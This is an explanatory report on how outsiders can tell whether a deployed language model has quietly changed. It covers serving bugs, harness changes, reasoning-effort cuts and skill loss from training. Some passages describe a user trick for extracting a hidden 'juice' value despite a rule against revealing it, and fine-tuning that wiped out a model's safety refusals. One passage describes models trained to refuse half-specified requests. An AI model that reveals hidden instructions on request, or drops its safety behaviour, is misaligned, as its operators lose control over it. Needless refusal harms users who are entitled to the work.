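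A claim about a model is "bound" if a later reader can use the model's name to identify the configuration it describes, and "unbound" if not. An unbound claim may have been true when it was made. Suppose one laboratory reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with poisons, and another later measures 90%. If the name reliably identifies one configuration, one of the laboratories made a mistake or they used different methods. If it doesn't, the model may have changed, and the second laboratory can't tell whether it did. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o shortly before the update couldn't know whether their findings still held.

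Ordinary software rarely has this problem, because a security warning can name an exact version and anyone can check a file's hash. Abraham and Bucknall looked for similar ways to identify models at nine AI developers and seven hosting services. All nine developers offered versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model behind the API was the one described in the safety report. The hosts' main failing was that they did not fully disclose changes such as lower precision.

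Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for regulators and others who make high-stakes decisions, and outside monitoring for researchers who mainly need a warning that something has changed. Under their definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, which leaves open the difficult question of what counts as material. If every software patch counted, almost all safety results would expire within days, but if only new weights counted, a provider could rewrite the system prompt and keep the old results.

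Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in what the system can do, a measurable drift in its behaviour, and the replacement of an important component. The tests in this section could help identify drift, but they are so sensitive that the trigger threshold would have to be well above the smallest change they can detect.

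## Finding which part of the service changed

A change in a model's answers can come from any stage between the user's input and the weights. Even the developer may not know which stage caused it, because many serving faults produce no error message. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that serve language models, calls such failures silent. The server reports success and passes its health checks, but the answer is wrong. An outsider can narrow down the cause by sending the same request along two paths that differ at only one stage.

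### Changing one stage at a time

The investigator starts with the exact setup in which the request failed and changes one thing. If the problem disappears, they reverse the change to see whether the problem returns. Starting from a clean installation and adding pieces is less reliable because some faults appear only when two conditions occur together.

A few attempts are enough to detect a large difference. Suppose a coding tool fails a task eight times out of ten, while the same request fails once in ten when sent straight to the API. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.5% of the time. That is good evidence of a real difference, even if you test all seven contrasts below.

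| The request fails in | It works in | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The developer's API | The harness: system prompt, tools, handling of earlier messages |
| The new client software | An older version of it | The code on the user's computer |
| One cloud host | Another host of the same model | That host's hardware, serving software or routing |
| A resumed session | A fresh session | The handling of conversation history |
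| Default settings | Settings chosen by hand | A changed default |
| One account | Another account at the same moment | Routing, a limit on the plan, or an experiment on some users |
| A program started by the coding tool | The same program started by hand | The environment in which the tool runs programs |

If the request fails on every path, the weights are the most likely cause, though a fault shared by all the paths would produce the same result.

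Claude Code sends its effort level to the API with every request. If that level has been lowered and an investigator copies it into a direct API request, the product and the API will give equally poor answers, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the product didn't cause the decline. It's safer to test the API twice, once with the product's settings and once with the settings the user expected. The investigator can also capture the full request with a proxy, a program that records traffic between the tool and the server, and then run an ablation, which means replaying the request with one element removed at a time, such as a single line of the system prompt.

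The quickest way to find the client release that introduced a fault is to test the middle release, then repeat with whichever half must contain the one at fault. This takes four rounds for sixteen releases. But reinstalling an old client doesn't restore the whole old service, because developers can switch features on and off from their own servers. The name of a setting can also be misleading. When Anthropic added an "xhigh" effort level to Claude Code for Opus 4.7, selecting it with other models gave "high" effort.

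Resumed sessions usually differ from fresh ones in length and idle time, and either can cause problems on its own. A short session left idle for two hours tests the effect of idle time, and a long session without a break tests the effect of length.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

In August 2025, Claude users complained about broken code and contradictory answers. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly swapped the model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic first reported a fault that had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). On 9 September, its status notice *Model output quality* (2025) described two more bugs. On 17 September, the company published an engineering postmortem that listed three bugs in all. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*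 (2025) gives most of the details.

| Bug | Models and dates | What happened | Contrast likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September | Some requests went to the wrong type of server | Many new sessions, on several accounts |
| Output corruption | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Misconfigured Google chips chose very unlikely tokens, which produced odd characters and broken code | A host that uses different chips |
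| Token selection | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks | A compiler error on Google chips disrupted the search for the most probable tokens | A host that uses different chips |

The routing bug grew worse on 29 August and peaked on the 31st, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is higher because each person sends many requests. Kellogg (2025) points out in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the routing was also "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One user could therefore get bad responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

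When routing is sticky, an outsider is more likely to find the bug by testing in many separate sessions. If 16% of new sessions go to the wrong server, ten requests in one session have about a 16% chance of hitting the bug. Sending each request in its own session raises the chance of hitting it at least once to about 83%, provided the service routes each session independently.

A fault like this is hard to see in average scores. If the misrouted answers were 10 points less accurate than normal, the overall score would have dropped by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour. Confirming a drop that small takes about 4,600 questions common to both tests when the results differ on 15% of them.

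Anthropic's own tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the passage Willison quotes. For example, it may correct a wrong line before a test grades the result. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading users' conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback. Because the bugs affected different models and chips at different rates, the complaints didn't seem to have a common cause. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service.

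### The Codex inquiry

OpenAI ran many of the same comparisons in October 2025, when it looked into complaints about Codex. It moved all its employees to the setup customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the machine that produced it. For a week, one team worked only on proposing and testing possible causes.

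OpenAI found slightly worse performance on some of its older hardware and stopped using it. Its tests also confirmed that performance in a session got worse each time Codex condensed the conversation, which it was doing in a growing share of sessions. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in token selection made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, such as from English to Korean. When the model couldn't edit a file, it sometimes deleted and re-created it, which could go wrong if something interrupted the process.

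OpenAI found that neither web search nor two months of prompt changes had made Codex worse, and that client versions from 0.40 onwards showed no decline. An update had added two line breaks around the descriptions of the model's tools, but these made no difference either. OpenAI also noticed that customers were connecting more outside tools to Codex, which did better with simpler setups in its tests. It didn't estimate how many complaints each fault it did find explained.

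The inquiry missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) traced it to a release of 1 October 2025. For security, the Codex client had begun removing the settings that tell other programs where to find shared code libraries. On some computers, programs that Codex started then fell back on much slower libraries. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The developer johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold and credited johnzfitch.

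OpenAI had tested the faulty release, but the problem arose only on computers with particular library setups. A customer could have found it by running the same program inside and outside Codex. The fault can't explain the complaints of mid-September, since it came two weeks later. It slowed down users' programs without making the model worse, but a user who watched a task time out could not easily have told which of the two had happened.

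### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced that spring's complaints to three changes in the harness and found no fault in the API. The first change had been made seven weeks earlier.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message in the program. Many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. The company restored the higher default on 7 April. According to VentureBeat (2026), that day's changelog listed business customers, people paying through the API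 and users of other companies' clouds. Individual subscribers weren't listed, so some of them may have stayed on medium longer.

A second problem came from an attempt to make old sessions resume faster. Anthropic's servers temporarily keep a processed copy of a conversation, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour of inactivity the copy was gone, so Anthropic decided to delete the model's older reasoning once, leaving less text to reprocess. The change, released on 26 March, had a bug that repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made earlier choices, and users reported forgetfulness and repetition. The bug also stopped the servers from reusing their processed copies, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits sooner.

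The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, and an internal experiment made it even harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Customers who often return to old sessions were the most exposed. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open in late April and estimated spending more time in old sessions than in new ones.

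On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a system prompt instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

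An outside tracker would almost certainly have missed a loss of that size. MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day, or 200 in four days, and by the thresholds in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change over 200 tasks must reach 6 or 7 points to be significant. One Reddit user said that the instruction was still in the prompt after its supposed removal and wrote a script to counteract it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) treats the improvement that followed as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five habits at once, so the improvement doesn't show which of them caused the trouble.

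### The Laurenzo audit

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, posted an audit of Claude Code on GitHub on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. It covered 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. A version under Vanik's account, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), says that Claude wrote the report from Vanik's logs, which ran from 30 January to 1 April.

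The audit's strongest evidence was a change in how Claude worked. It read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik interrupted it more than six times as often. Counting these actions doesn't require access to the model's reasoning. A model that thinks less would plausibly check less, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had lowered the default effort in early March. Laurenzo was therefore right that something had changed in the product.

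Of Anthropic's three causes, only the lower default effort could have affected most of the March data in the audit. The deletion bug began a week before the logs ended, and the brevity instruction came two weeks after they ended. The dates therefore don't support InfoQ's claim that the symptoms in the audit closely match all three causes.

The audit's main explanation was wrong, or at least unsupported. It linked the decline to a change Anthropic introduced between 5 and 12 March, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the change affected only what appeared on the screen. The audit's own figures support him, since the typical length of Claude's reasoning had already fallen by an estimated 67% in late February, before Anthropic hid any of it.

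That estimate has problems too. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a code whose length closely tracked the length of the visible text (a correlation of 0.97 in 7,146 blocks). Vanik used the signatures to estimate the length of reasoning that was no longer visible. But Cherny's reply implies that the visible text had been a summary, in which case the method was calibrated on summaries rather than the full reasoning. VentureBeat reports that a developer on X then treated the 67% fall as a measure of how much "dumber" Claude had become, although the figure describes the length of the reasoning, not the quality of the work.

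The audit also inferred that Anthropic was reducing the model's thinking when its servers were busy. After 8 March, the median length of the signatures varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, compared with 2.6-fold before. But the hour with the highest median contained only 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest contained 50. Without those two hours, the variation is 2.6-fold again. The data are therefore not good evidence that Anthropic adjusted thinking to demand.

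The audit also reported an 80-fold rise in API requests between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341, and attributed it partly to wasted work. But the report acknowledges that Vanik went from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more in early March. The February total is also implausibly low. Vanik typed 5,608 prompts that month, and each should have produced at least one request, so the logs were probably incomplete.

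The decline in February remains unexplained. Cherny pointed out that when Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on 9 February, it also made "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think, the default. The audit's baseline for reasoning length ended the day before, so part of the fall may reflect the new model and setting. The work may also have varied. The largest weekly fall in files read per edit, from 21.8 to 6.3, came in early February, within the period that the audit treats as good.

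Cherny later found evidence that adaptive thinking could cause errors. After reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported that every request had been set to high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, but was correct on turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was, but the postmortem doesn't mention adaptive thinking, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

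Other outside evidence was mixed. A GitHub user analysed nearly 120,000 API calls and concluded that Anthropic had cut the time it kept processed conversations from an hour to five minutes. An Anthropic employee confirmed a deliberate change on 6 March but denied that it made the service worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security firm's measurement of a 47% drop in code quality, but doesn't give enough detail to check it. It also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7 and 51% with the older Opus 4.1. This comparison of two models provides almost no evidence about a decline during the spring.

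### When several causes look like one

Anthropic's dates show how the three changes overlapped.

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Repeated deletion of reasoning | Brevity instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes, after an hour's idle time | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No, at least for the customers in the changelog | Yes, after an hour's idle time | No |
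| 10 to 15 April | No, with the same exception | No, after updating | No |
| 16 to 20 April | No | No, after updating | Yes |

Someone who used the default settings and often returned to old sessions would have seen Claude get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March. A colleague who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Together on a forum, their complaints would look like a steady decline, which is also what users would expect if a company were gradually reducing quality to save money. Separating the complaints by date, settings and type of session would have shown that quality dropped in distinct steps.

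On 26 March, the day the deletion bug began, Anthropic also announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster at busy times, which it expected to affect about 7% of users. A customer who reached their limit early that week could have been affected by the announced change, the bug or both.

Investigators can also stop searching too soon after finding one real cause. In early April, Cherny correctly identified the lower default effort as a reason for the complaints and told users how to raise it. But the deletion bug was still active, and raising the effort wouldn't have fixed it. An investigator who finds a cause should correct it and repeat the original test. If the score recovers only partly, there is another cause to find.

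The three changes also differ in intent. Anthropic meant to shorten answers and to delete old reasoning once, but it didn't mean to damage the model's coding or memory. It chose to lower the default effort, accepting slightly worse results for more speed, and told users about it. That change therefore fits the definition of a cost-saving cut, even if the aim wasn't to save money. In the same postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is accurate only if changing the product's default thinking time doesn't count as degrading the model.

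## Recognising cuts made to save computing

A developer can spend less computing on each answer by lowering the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026. It can also send some requests to a smaller model or store the weights at lower numerical precision. All three can lower quality, but they change the number of tokens, the speed and the score in different ways.

### How each cut works

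The effort setting can be as simple as a line of text. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the system prompt of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, contains a line such as "Reasoning: low", and that training teaches the model how much to think when it sees that line. A developer can therefore cut reasoning by editing a word or a number, without touching the weights. The model then writes fewer tokens before it answers, but it writes each one about as fast as before:

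response time = wait before the first token + (tokens written / tokens per second).

At 80 tokens a second, a model takes 150 seconds to generate 12,000 tokens and 75 seconds to generate 6,000. APIs usually report how many reasoning tokens an answer used, even when they hide the reasoning text, because customers pay for those tokens.

Routing changes which model answers a request. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, treats model size and reasoning effort as separate choices. GPT-5.6, for example, comes in three sizes, and each can run with low or high reasoning effort. A smaller model usually writes faster but stores fewer facts, and extra reasoning can't supply the missing ones. If a router sends only some requests to the smaller model, the answers fall into two groups that differ in speed, length and style.

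Lower precision means storing each weight with fewer digits. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced values in that range, so a weight of 0.137 is rounded to 0.135. Four bits allow 16 values, and the same weight is rounded to 0.160. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, 100 at eight and 50 at four. At lower precision the chip reads less data for each token, so it can usually generate text faster or serve more customers at once.

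| Cut | Reasoning tokens | Tokens per second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning | Fewer | About the same | Falls where long thought helps |
| Smaller model for some requests | Often two groups | Often two groups | Falls on hard problems and obscure facts |
| Lower precision | About the same | Often higher | Small or no fall at 8 bits, often larger at 4 |

Speed is the least reliable of these traces. A busy server slows every model, and a developer can make a model faster without making it worse. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes savings at every major layer of the company's systems, including the software that runs the models. A sudden rise in speed is a reason to run a quality test, but it isn't evidence of a cut.

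### Why hard problems suffer most

Most questions need little thought. If a model can solve a problem in 500 tokens, switching to a setting that encourages 6,000 tokens of thinking instead of 12,000 makes no difference. The switch puts problems that take 9,000 tokens at risk. Results on the hardest problems hardly change, because the model fails them at any setting.

Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. At high effort the model solves 58 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, scoring 78%. At medium effort it solves 57 and 14, scoring 71%. Its success rate falls by less than 2 percentage points on the easy tasks and by 15 on the hard ones. Someone who uses the model to find bugs in a large program would have good reason to complain, even though someone who uses it for emails would notice nothing.

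Lower precision can also hurt long problems because the added risk of a mistake at each step accumulates. If that risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3% and a single mistake ruins the answer, success on a ten-step problem falls from 99% to 97%, but on a 200-step problem it falls from 82% to 55%. Real models catch some of their own mistakes, so the actual drop should be smaller.

### The effort-curve test

OpenAI lets API customers run GPT-5.6 at six effort levels. An outsider can run the same tasks at every level, plot the score against the average number of tokens, and see where the suspect version falls on the plot.

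Philipp Dubach's *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* gives such a curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, with cost instead of tokens. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks.

| Effort level | Cost of a task (estimate) | Score on the index | Extra cost per point gained from the previous level |
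|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.18 | 51 | – |
| Medium | $0.29 | 56 | 2 cents |
| High | $0.43 | 57 | 14 cents |
| Xhigh | $0.63 | 59 | 10 cents |
| Max | $0.95 | 61 | 16 cents |

Moving from high to medium saves about a third of the cost and loses one point, which makes the cut tempting and hard to detect from an average score. On an ordinary test with right and wrong answers, confirming a one-point fall can take more than 10,000 questions given to both versions. The drop in tokens is much easier to detect. If the suspect version uses fewer tokens than the earlier one on at least 18 of 20 tasks, chance alone would produce that result about once in 5,000 tries.

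Suppose a model scores 78% with 12,000 tokens at high effort and 71% with 6,000 at medium. A suspect version, supposedly running at high effort, scores 71% with 6,100 tokens. This nearly matches the medium result, so it is consistent with an effort cut. If the suspect version had scored 71% with 12,000 tokens, less reasoning couldn't explain the drop, and the investigator should consider lower precision, a different model, a training side effect or a fault in the harness. A score of 78% with 6,000 tokens would mean the model had become more efficient. Telling 78% from 71% reliably takes about 240 questions given to both versions, if they disagree on 15% of them.

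An effort cut and routing to a smaller model can produce the same averages. Suppose the service answers half the requests with the full model at high effort and sends the rest to a small model that scores 64% with 200 tokens. The average is again 71% with 6,100 tokens, so the investigator has to look at individual answers. After an effort cut, repeated attempts at one hard task should mostly use about half the usual tokens, whereas with routing some attempts use the usual number and others almost none.

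The curve has to come from the same model as the suspect version, because a newer model may perform better with the same number of tokens. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat its predecessor on a set of software repair tasks at the same medium effort while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. It also helps to measure the curve before complaints begin. If a developer quietly makes the model think less at "high", a new run at "high" will match the suspect version, and only an older token count will show that the setting has changed.

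Modes that use several agents need a separate curve. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, estimates that a Codex session uses 50,000 to 150,000 tokens at medium effort, and that an Ultra session with four sub-agents uses 300,000 to 900,000. The extra work doesn't always help. Dubach found that the agents sometimes expanded the plan, checked one another's work and kept finding reasons to continue. A change that makes the model start fewer agents could cut total tokens by more than half without shortening any agent's reasoning.

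### GPT-5.6 Sol and its "juice"

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. Demand for Sol was higher than the company had expected, and many subscribers found that it quickly used up their allowances. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, announced that OpenAI was temporarily lifting the five-hour usage limit. Sottiaux added in the same post, reproduced in Willison (2026), that the company was rolling out changes to make Sol "more efficient across the board", with the exact effect "to be quantified and shared".

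"More efficient" could mean that OpenAI was producing the same tokens more cheaply or that Sol was writing fewer of them. Either would make a subscriber's allowance last longer, so subscribers couldn't tell from the usage meter which had happened.

Sottiaux soon gave a fuller explanation, which included some of both. According to Latent Space's summary, improvements to the serving software gave subscribers roughly 10% more usage. OpenAI had also fixed a tendency to start too many agents at the high and xhigh levels, and had reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort, which users and staff call "juice". The summary doesn't give the size or direction of those changes. Their timing and the complaints of a "nerf" suggest that at least some had lowered the effort, which would fit the definition of a cost-saving cut.

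OpenAI also reduced how much text Sol could keep in view in Codex, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. Sottiaux said on 13 July that the larger limit had used up more of subscribers' allowances than intended, and that the company would work to restore it in the following days. Users were still asking for the larger limit on 21 July and in early August. After a safety margin, the usable space had fallen from 353,400 tokens to 258,400, so Codex had to condense long conversations sooner. OpenAI's 2025 inquiry had found that performance in a session got worse each time Codex condensed the conversation. An effort-curve test made of short tasks would not detect this reduction.

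The juice experiments were over by mid-July, but the smaller limit lasted longer. A late-July complaint about a long coding session could therefore be accurate even though OpenAI had reversed the change to reasoning.

Users also disagreed about what had drained their allowances. One developer, theo, worked backwards from usage data and blamed a combination of long conversations, extra agents and the faster, more expensive mode, then corrected a detail about billing. Some people accused OpenAI of weakening the model, while others, including its own chief executive, Sam Altman, praised its openness. OpenAI's computers were under pressure, however. Latent Space (2026) reports Altman saying that use of Codex and ChatGPT Work, its companion for office tasks, had grown 2.5-fold in a week, and that demand for Sol might cause problems while the infrastructure caught up. This gives OpenAI a motive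 for cutting reasoning but doesn't show how far it did so.

### Can a model report its own effort?

The juice number seems to come from OpenAI's hidden instructions. Willison reproduced a leaked GPT-5 prompt containing the line "Juice: 64". He thought the prompt was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it. Users who questioned GPT-5.1 through the API got juice numbers of 16 at low effort, 64 at medium and 256 at high. Because the number follows the effort setting so closely, the model can probably read it.

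The juice number is a poor measure of how much a model thinks, though. In late June 2026, some users believed that Codex was secretly giving them Sol when they selected GPT-5.5. 宝玉 (2026), a Chinese-language commentator on X, shared a test that asked the model to divide its juice number by 2, multiply by 10 and divide by 5. These steps give back the original number and were presumably meant to get round a rule against revealing it. An answer of 128 supposedly meant Sol. 宝玉 got 768, which users associated with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

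Before Sol's release, people hoped to see 128 because it meant they had the better model. Anyone who saw 128 in July and remembered 768 could easily have mistaken it for a sixfold cut. Digital Today reported another leak, in which the number rose from 768 to 960 in the new generation. Each model learns in training what a given number means, so 128 in one may produce more thought than 768 in another.

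The reports conflict even for a single model. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* gives 64 for the Extended level, while TestingCatalog gives 48. Both give 18 for Standard. OpenAI may have changed Extended between the two reports, or one of them may be wrong.

A model may also make up a number. The June test used a prompt saying that the model "should see" a juice value, which encourages it to supply one even if it can't see one. A better check is to ask in 20 new conversations at each effort level, without suggesting that a number exists in any particular place. If the answers are consistent and rise with the setting, the model is probably reading a real value. If the number then falls in the same product, with the same model and setting, that is decent evidence that someone edited the configuration. To find out whether the model does less reasoning,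 the investigator still has to count reasoning tokens on a fixed set of tasks.

### Less thinking by accident

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Windows Central's *Sam Altman Touted GPT-5 as Revolutionary* describes how ChatGPT now showed users a single model instead of a choice of several. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that selected between them based on how difficult the question was and whether the user asked it to think hard.

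The next day, Altman wrote on X that the router had been broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also said that OpenAI would adjust how the router chose between models and make it clearer which model was answering. The fault presumably sent hard questions to the fast model. To a user, this would look the same as OpenAI deliberately saving money by giving fewer people the reasoning model.

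If a hard question got an instant, wrong answer by default but a slow, correct one when the user selected the reasoning model by hand, the router was the likely cause. This comparison wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI intended the result. The router fault also can't explain every complaint from that week, since some users said GPT-5 was slow, and a router stuck on the fast model should have made it faster.

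An effort cut can also happen by accident. In *BYOK does not send the "reasoning_effort" parameter for GPT-5.6 models*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, staff confirmed that the editor didn't pass on the user's chosen effort level when it connected through a custom address. Someone who selected max would have got the receiving server's default instead. On an effort curve, this looks the same as a secret cut by OpenAI. One user exposed the fault by capturing the outgoing request, which didn't contain the setting.

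### The argument over disclosure

Developers have good reasons to adjust how much their models think. Computing is limited, so long reasoning on a simple question can mean a longer wait or a smaller allowance for someone else. Vaughan estimates that five to ten Ultra tasks can use up a five-hour allowance that would cover 75 to 400 ordinary tasks. Many users who complained about Sol in July wanted it to use less computing, and developers have to run experiments to find out how much they can reduce its reasoning without making its answers worse. Telling people they are in the low-effort group would affect the results, since some would start noticing mistakes they had previously overlooked.

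Subscribers can reply that they paid for a particular product. Someone who selects "high" has chosen to trade speed for quality, and an experiment that lowers the effort behind "high" overrides that choice without lowering the price. The developer saves computing, but the customer has to deal with any bug the model misses and may waste hours rewriting prompts or looking for a fault in their own code. In its guide for programmers, OpenAI recommends keeping the same effort level when moving to GPT-5.6, then comparing the results with those from one level lower. That is sensible, but subscribers can't make the comparison if the level changes without notice.

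A developer has a much weaker case for silence when it changes an effort level that the user picked than when it changes a default. Users who dislike a new default can select another setting, but they can't opt out of a hidden change to what "high" does. A developer could also run experiments without complete secrecy by asking for volunteers, telling them that their effort level may vary without saying when, and publishing the result afterwards.

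In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for choosing how much thought ChatGPT puts into an answer. This gives them more control, but they still can't tell from the slider's position how much reasoning the model does. Codex users who wanted the larger limit back also asked OpenAI to announce such changes in the product's changelog and not only on X. A useful changelog entry about reasoning effort would give the typical number of reasoning tokens at each level on a fixed set of tasks, before and after the change.

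## Testing whether a lost skill is damaged, hidden or gone

If a model loses a skill while the service works properly and each answer gets as much computing as before, the cause is probably in the weights. The investigator then has to find out whether the skill is still there, which elicitation can show by drawing it out again. Accidental losses can be as easy to reverse as deliberate ones, so a skill's easy return doesn't prove that a developer hid it.

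### How training lowers skills by accident

Training a model for one purpose changes weights that it also uses for others. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models were trained on general material mixed with either legal or medical material, then compared with the originals on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, one large Qwen model did slightly better on general knowledge and on following instructions but 16.4% worse on tests in several languages, so checking only the first two skills would have missed the decline.

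The worst losses came from instruction fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These are the average changes after legal training, relative to each family's original results.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting tasks that lack some details | −17.5% | −54.9% | No marked fall |
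| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Some of these changes may be harmless, since a shorter answer can be better. But if a model used to make a sensible attempt at a user's half-specified requests and now refuses them, the user would reasonably say it had become worse. Llama's results in other languages also fell by up to 29.4%.

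Preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people like better, did much less damage than instruction fine-tuning. Under matched conditions, the average loss was 2.71% for preference training and 12.66% for instruction fine-tuning. Preference training also reversed some of the earlier damage, reducing Llama's loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another gets the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the individual questions that models answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Some of those changes are luck, because a model can guess right the first time and wrong the second. For questions with k options, the researchers subtract

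expected lucky losses = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy).

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, the formula attributes 2 apparent losses per 100 questions to luck. It assumes that which questions the model guesses on before training is unrelated to which it guesses on afterward. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, luck explains about 5 per 100, so the method probably overstates forgetting somewhat.

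Harmon and colleagues tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. The largest losses were on questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths and logic often improved. Larger models usually forgot less. Narrow training on code did more harm, but part of the apparent loss was a change in how the models formatted their answers. When asked to choose a lettered option, some coding models gave the number beside it or put the answer inside a program.

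Training goals can also conflict. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their reasoning accuracy by 15.16 and 14.64 points. A different set of safety examples harmed reasoning less but was also less effective at making the models safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and question answering among the other skills that alignment training can weaken.

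The size of this loss depends partly on how the developer writes the training examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting safety examples in the style of the model that will learn from them. Compared with ordinary training on the same material, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with one set of examples and 21.2% with another. The models had apparently lost reasoning skill partly because they were imitating another model's way of thinking, not because they had become safer. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposes another training method meant to avoid the loss.

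### Forgetting that reverses itself

A model can fail at a task while keeping the knowledge it needs. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, then trained it to answer questions about them. When they began teaching it about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

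To find out whether the old facts had survived, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. The retraining included no facts about the people in the test, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model already had. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training recovered to 96%. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped using them to answer the questions.

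Behavior that a developer deliberately trained into a model can disappear and return in the same way. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a little further training cut a Llama model's safety score from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%.

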